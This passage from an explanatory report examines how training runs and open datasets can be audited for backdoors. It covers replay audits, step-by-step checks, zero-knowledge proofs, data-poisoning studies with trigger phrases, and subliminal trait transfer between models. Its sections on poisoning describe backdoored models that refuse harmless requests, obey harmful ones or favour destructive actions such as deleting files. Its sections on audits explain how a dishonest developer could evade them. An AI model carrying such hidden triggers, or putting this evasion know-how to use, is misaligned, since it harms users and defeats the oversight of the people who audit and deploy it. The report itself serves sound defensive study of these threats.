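Xia and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of replays by concentrating on steps with unusual reports. In one test, they secretly quadrupled the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, at five of 100 steps. The auditor needed 12 checks for a 90 per cent chance of selecting an altered step, compared with 37 under random selection, and the median audit time fell by 49 per cent. Skipped updates did not stand out in the reports, and the same strategy needed 46 checks and took 38 per cent longer than random selection.

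The team set these numbers of checks based on which steps it had altered, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The provider also writes the reports that guide the selection, and a developer hiding a backdoor would have good reason to send unremarkable reports for the altered steps. When the team substituted such reports for five altered steps in a 200-step run, the guided method needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for random selection.

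The team also simulated a range of attacks on a larger scale and included a control called "committed poison", in which the dataset declared by the client and the provider already contained the harmful examples and the provider trained on it faithfully. The detection rate for this control was 0 per cent.

The simulation counts a step as a violation only if it departs from the declared recipe, and none of these steps did, so the result was true by definition. The control is still useful because it clearly shows the limit of replay. Even an auditor who replayed every step would accept this run, because replay checks whether the training followed the recipe, not whether the recipe is safe.

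### Checking each step as it happens

In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (October 2025) propose Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which an auditor checks the work during training instead of afterwards. They imagine a supervisor who suspects a member of the team. After each step, the trainer hands over the new weights and the examples it claims to have used. The auditor repeats the step from the previous weights, but updates only the last layer or the last few layers. If the auditor's version of those layers differs too much from the trainer's, the auditor rejects the step before the trainer can build on it.

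This saves time because the auditor skips most of the calculations that adjust the earlier layers. For one of the models, a check took about a third as long as the training step.

The team tested the method by fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights each. The trainer claimed to have used clean examples but had poisoned some of them, so that a trigger would make the model refuse harmless requests or obey harmful ones. For three of the models, comparing only the last layer revealed the tampering even when just 10 per cent of the examples in a step were poisoned.

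The exception was a Llama model, for which the last layer gave a clear signal only when 50 per cent of the examples were poisoned. The attack also worked best on this model at low levels of poisoning. With 10 per cent of the examples poisoned, the trigger made it refuse 56 per cent of the time, compared with 16 to 43 per cent for the others. The least demanding form of the check, which used only the last layer, therefore failed at low levels of poisoning on the model most vulnerable to them, although including a few more layers improved detection.

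Like Proof-of-Learning, this method accepts differences up to a threshold, which the auditor sets by measuring how much honest reruns vary. Xia and colleagues object to such thresholds because a dishonest trainer could make many changes that each stay within them. Seddik and colleagues tested a trainer who secretly ran up to three extra poisoned steps between checks, which made the tampering easier to detect. They did not test a trainer who adjusted the attack to stay below the threshold.

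ReplayAudit avoids the problem by requiring an exact match, but it repeats the selected steps in full. Both methods assume that the auditor has the same hardware as the trainer, and both require giving the auditor access to the examples and the weights.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A developer who won't show the data or weights even to an auditor could use a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical certificate that lets the auditor check that a computation was done correctly without learning anything else about it. The developer first publishes commitments to the data and the finished weights, then proves that the agreed training method, applied to the committed data, produces the committed weights.

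Such a proof can cover every step, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on a sample happening to include any false step. Checking the proof usually takes much less work than repeating the computation, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026).

The drawback is that the proof is slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system from 2024, took 882 seconds to prove a single training step on an image network with about 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a run with as many steps as Open-1B's would take more than two years, and Open-1B has 160 times as many weights as that network.

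Fine-tuning is less demanding to prove because it adjusts fewer weights in fewer steps. Xia and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, a system for proving LoRA fine-tuning, which takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step by its developers' measurements. Xia and colleagues trained their own 7-billion-weight model at about 3.5 seconds per step. These figures come from different set-ups, but they suggest that even a short fine-tuning run would take many times longer to prove than to carry out.

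Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by leaving the training out of the proof. Their system, zkLLMPoT (October 2026), certifies the finished model's score on a test. The auditor chooses what to measure, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor then picks the test texts, and the developer proves the committed model's score on them. Because the weights are fixed before the texts are chosen, the developer can't adapt the model to the test or substitute a better one.

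The team estimates that a proof would take between 41 and 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof would take less than half a second. These figures are sums of separate timings for the main operations on artificial inputs, not timings of a complete proof for a real model. The developer would also need to commit to the model's weights once, which would take a few minutes for one of the smaller models.

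A zkLLMPoT proof would be equally valid if the developer had trained on undeclared data or edited the weights by hand, even though "PoT" stands for "proof of training". The proof works well for claims about average performance, such as a low error on medical texts. But a backdoored model can get the same score as a clean one unless the auditor's texts happen to contain the trigger. The bank's test of its loan classifier on old applications had the same weakness. Liang and colleagues warn against reading a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

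### What a matching run leaves open

If volunteers replayed all 80,957 steps of Open-1B and every hash matched, they would know that the published data, code and seed produce the published weights. The developer could not have added secret examples, edited the weights by hand or replaced the declared random numbers with others. Methods that search a finished model for a trigger cannot rule out any of these.

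The result would apply only to the training that the record covers. Open-1B is a base model, trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. Anyone who trains it further into an assistant changes the weights, so they would have to publish another record.

The developer also chose the code. It is much shorter than the list of weights, and people can read it, so outside experts have a reasonable chance of noticing an instruction that doesn't belong. They would need to read the replay program and RepOps as well. Replaying the run is no substitute for this reading, because a replay executes a suspicious instruction just like any other.

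The choice of data is harder to check. The auditor knows which documents the model learned from, but there are 332 million of them, and reading each for one minute would take more than 600 years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore overstate what an audit can do when they write that it lets someone be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". An auditor can compare the dataset with the four public collections and repeat the team's three simple filters, which would show whether Gensyn had added documents of its own. But poisoned documents already planted in one of those collections would pass this comparison and every replay.

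## Backdoors carried by openly published training data

A replay cannot expose a backdoor that was in the published data, so a checker would have to find the documents that create it, and there may be very few of them.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study of how few poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The backdoor was harmless and made the model write gibberish after a particular phrase.

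The backdoor worked at all four model sizes with 250 documents, but did not work reliably at any size with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The number of documents also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned finished models and when it taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German.

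More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also don't know whether planting complicated behaviour would take more documents. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models, and that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or safety rules than ones that produce gibberish.

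Later evidence on whether planted behaviour survives further training is mixed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned the data for models with up to 1.3 billion weights to plant preferences for one company over another that needed no trigger. After training on clean data to act as assistants, the two largest models kept less than 15 per cent of the effect. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports backdoors that survived all the usual stages of later training on clean data.

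### What open-data projects publish

Most companies that release a model's weights keep its training data private. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes both for its OLMo models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the latest family comes with the data for every stage of training, the code for filtering the data and training the models, saved states from during training, and logs. Two universities and the national supercomputing centre in Switzerland released a similar model, Apertus, in September 2025. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes it as fully transparent about its data pipelines, training code and evaluation metrics.

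How much an outsider can check depends on where the data came from. For Olmo 3, the main sources are:

| Data | Origin | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, 76% of the tokens in the first stage | Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | Run the published filters on the same archive and compare the results |
| Scientific PDFs, 14% | Ai2's own crawler | Read the extracted text and look up papers that are still online |
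| Code, mathematics and encyclopaedias, 10% | Existing public collections | Compare the text with those collections |
| Synthetic text, about 57% of the tokens in the second stage | Largely the output of other models | Read the text, but probably not regenerate it exactly |

Ettinger and colleagues say that the released datasets, which are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled, contain every token the models trained on. An outsider would have to repeat the training to confirm this, and the team puts the computing cost of the largest model at $2.75 million.

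The first-stage dataset contains 3.87 billion documents, including some repeats. If 250 were poisoned, they would make up about one in 15 million. Reading the whole dataset at a minute per document would take more than 7,000 years. Nobody knows whether 250 would be enough to poison Olmo 3, because its larger version has 32 billion weights and was trained on about 20 times as much text as the largest models in the 2025 study.

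### Searching a corpus

Someone who already knows the trigger can search for it quickly. An index called infini-gram counts how often an exact string appears in trillions of tokens. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) used it to count phrases in two open datasets, the Pile and Dolma 1.7, which total about 3 trillion tokens. The index distinguishes capital from small letters and straight from curly apostrophes, so each variant needed its own search. The paper also used Dolma 1.7 as a stand-in for OLMo 2's training data, which was a somewhat different mixture. A search for a trigger could fail for either reason.

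Ai2's tool OlmoTrace takes a model's answer and searches for training documents with exactly the same wording. The programmer Simon Willison asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself, and the answer got several facts wrong, including his employer. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, reports that the documents OlmoTrace found had nothing to do with him and only shared stock phrases with the answer. Even a better tool of this kind would need an example of the bad behaviour to start from, and someone who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to have one.

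A checker who doesn't know the trigger has to look for documents that seem suspicious. Published searches of open training data for planted triggers are hard to find. The closest example is probably Google's scan of Common Crawl for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page to take control of an AI system that reads it. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers searched for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms. There were an overwhelming number of false alarms because many pages quote prompt injections to explain them. A search for backdoors would be even harder, because a trigger can be any phrase and need not look like an instruction.

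Ai2's own filters are not designed to catch planted text. Graf and colleagues point out that the filters judge whole documents and remove text of poor quality, whereas planted text can be well written or form a small part of a good page. They estimated that text strangers add to other people's web pages could pass through these filters often enough to matter.

An AI model could read the entire dataset. Reading takes roughly a third as much computing as training, so a model the size of the larger Olmo 3 could do it for less than $1 million at the prices Ettinger and colleagues use. If it wrongly flagged one innocent document in 10,000, people would have to check about 387,000 false alarms to find the 250 poisoned documents. At a minute each, this would take one person about three years of work, which a large company or a government could easily afford. But the search would succeed only if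 the AI recognised the poisoned documents as suspicious.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Some harmful training data may contain nothing for a reader to recognise. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

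1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student started from the same model, but not when the two started from independently trained models. Their explanation is that the teacher's preference corresponds to a small shift in its weights. When a student with the same starting weights learns to imitate any of the teacher's outputs, its own weights tend to shift in a similar direction, so it picks up the preference.

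More recent experiments suggest that a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small models with 160 million weights. When the teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of the students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median increase among these was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points. The strongest transfers between different models often required so much training that the student became worse at language in general.

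Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, and often when they changed the instructions that came before the question. Tang and colleagues found it even when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed the original result but found large differences between models. One student based on Alibaba's Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for a control student. Students based on the French model Ministral hardly changed.

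An inspector who read the training data in these experiments would see only ordinary lists of numbers. Statistics may not help much either. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from a neutral teacher's, and its AUROC was 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50. But in the small models that Tang and colleagues used, the frequencies of individual numbers accounted for 40 to 92 per cent of the effect. A checker with a clean copy of such a teacher might therefore detect the difference by comparing how often each model produces each number.

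An AI auditor did no better in a test with more harmful behaviour. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) used teacher models that preferred destructive actions, such as deleting files, and removed the visible signs of that preference from the training records. The auditor recognised all five destructive examples in a trial, but flagged only one of the 1,200 remaining records for removal. Removing that record did not weaken the behaviour in students trained on the rest. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested several other ways of cleaning a dataset and also found that poisoning can survive them.

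Most of these traits are general preferences, which ordinary testing of the student can reveal. A hidden backdoor would be more serious, but there is weaker evidence that a teacher can pass one on in this way. In one of the agent experiments, the teacher learned to act destructively only after a trigger phrase, and its students did not inherit this behaviour at all. The result isn't conclusive, because that teacher had seen fewer destructive examples and may have learned the behaviour less well.

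Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, see some promise in measuring how each training example would change a model's weights instead of reading the example. In their experiments, the changes that subliminal data would cause were correlated with the direction inside the teacher that produced the trait. But a checker who doesn't know what trait to suspect would have no direction to compare these changes with. For unknown traits, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) recommends examining the teacher, the data and the training method, because its own checks of finished students were unreliable.

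This affects open datasets because other models wrote part of them. For example, Ai2 used Alibaba's Qwen3 to rewrite web pages about mathematics for Olmo 3's training data. Alibaba has not published Qwen3's own training data, so outsiders can read the rewritten pages but can't check what shaped the model that wrote them. There is no sign that Qwen3 passed on a hidden trait, and the two models' different starting points make that less likely. The risk is greater when a developer trains a new model on text from another version of the same model.

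### The designer's freedom in a corpus

The rules that produce Curve25519 fit on a page, and a sceptic can dispute only a few of them, but the rules for a training corpus are far longer. Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, which contained 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language reduced these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. One program then sorted the documents into 24 topics and another into 20 grades of quality, which made 480 groups. The team then decided how much of each topic to include and how often to repeat the best documents, up to seven times.

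Each step has a sensible explanation, but another team could have made many of the choices differently for equally sensible reasons. It might have allowed longer documents, used another definition of quality or repeated the best pages five times.

To choose the proportions of the topics, the team trained many small models on different mixtures and calculated which mixture should score best on a set of tests. This is a little like requiring a designer to choose the fastest curve, because it replaces a personal preference with a measurement. But the result depends on the tests, and the same method produced different mixtures when the team gave more weight to mathematics, programming or answering questions. The resulting mixture for web pages improved the average score but worsened results on 13 of 54 tasks.

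If a designer could defend just two proportions for each of the 24 topics, there would be 2²⁴ possible mixtures, almost 17 million, compared with about a million procedures behind the BADA55 curves. A full count would also have to include the filters, the quality grades and the choice of sources, and nobody could say exactly where the list of defensible options ends. The designer could use a public lottery to set the order of the documents, but not to decide what counts as a good document. The published reasons for a corpus are therefore much weaker evidence of innocence than those for Curve25519.

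### What publication still makes possible

Supporters of open data can accept all this and still argue that it is much better than closed data. Willison considers it a big disadvantage of other open-weight models that outsiders cannot audit their training data, and he sees the 250-document result as another reason to publish it. Anthropic similarly argues that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents first. Defenders can then inspect both the data and the finished model, using methods developed since.

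Even many readers could miss poisoned documents in a public dataset. Readers choosing documents at random from Olmo 3's first-stage dataset would together have to read nearly 11 million for an even chance of coming across one of 250 poisoned ones, and would then have to recognise it. They can do better by dividing up the work and sharing their search tools. Several developers may also use the same public collection, so one who finds a poisoned document can warn the others.

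Openness also helps attackers. Graf and colleagues note that projects such as OLMo reveal their exact sources and filters, which an attacker could study before planting anything. They don't yet know how much this would help. A dishonest developer gains nothing from this openness, because it already knows its own sources and filters.

Publication is most useful after someone has found a trigger. An investigator can search the data for the trigger phrase and trace the documents that contain it to a web page or a collection. The saved states may show when the model learned the behaviour, and other developers can check whether they used the same documents. A developer would also find it hard to remove the documents quietly once other people had downloaded copies. If the poisoning was subliminal, however, the phrase might not appear in the data.

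Finding the documents that carry the backdoor may not show who wrote them. If they are missing from the public archive that the developer claims to have used, the developer needs to explain how they got into the training data. If they are in the archive, an outsider may have planted them without the developer's knowledge, or the developer may have put them online itself. With closed data, an investigator could demonstrate the backdoor but would have to rely on the developer to explain where it came from.
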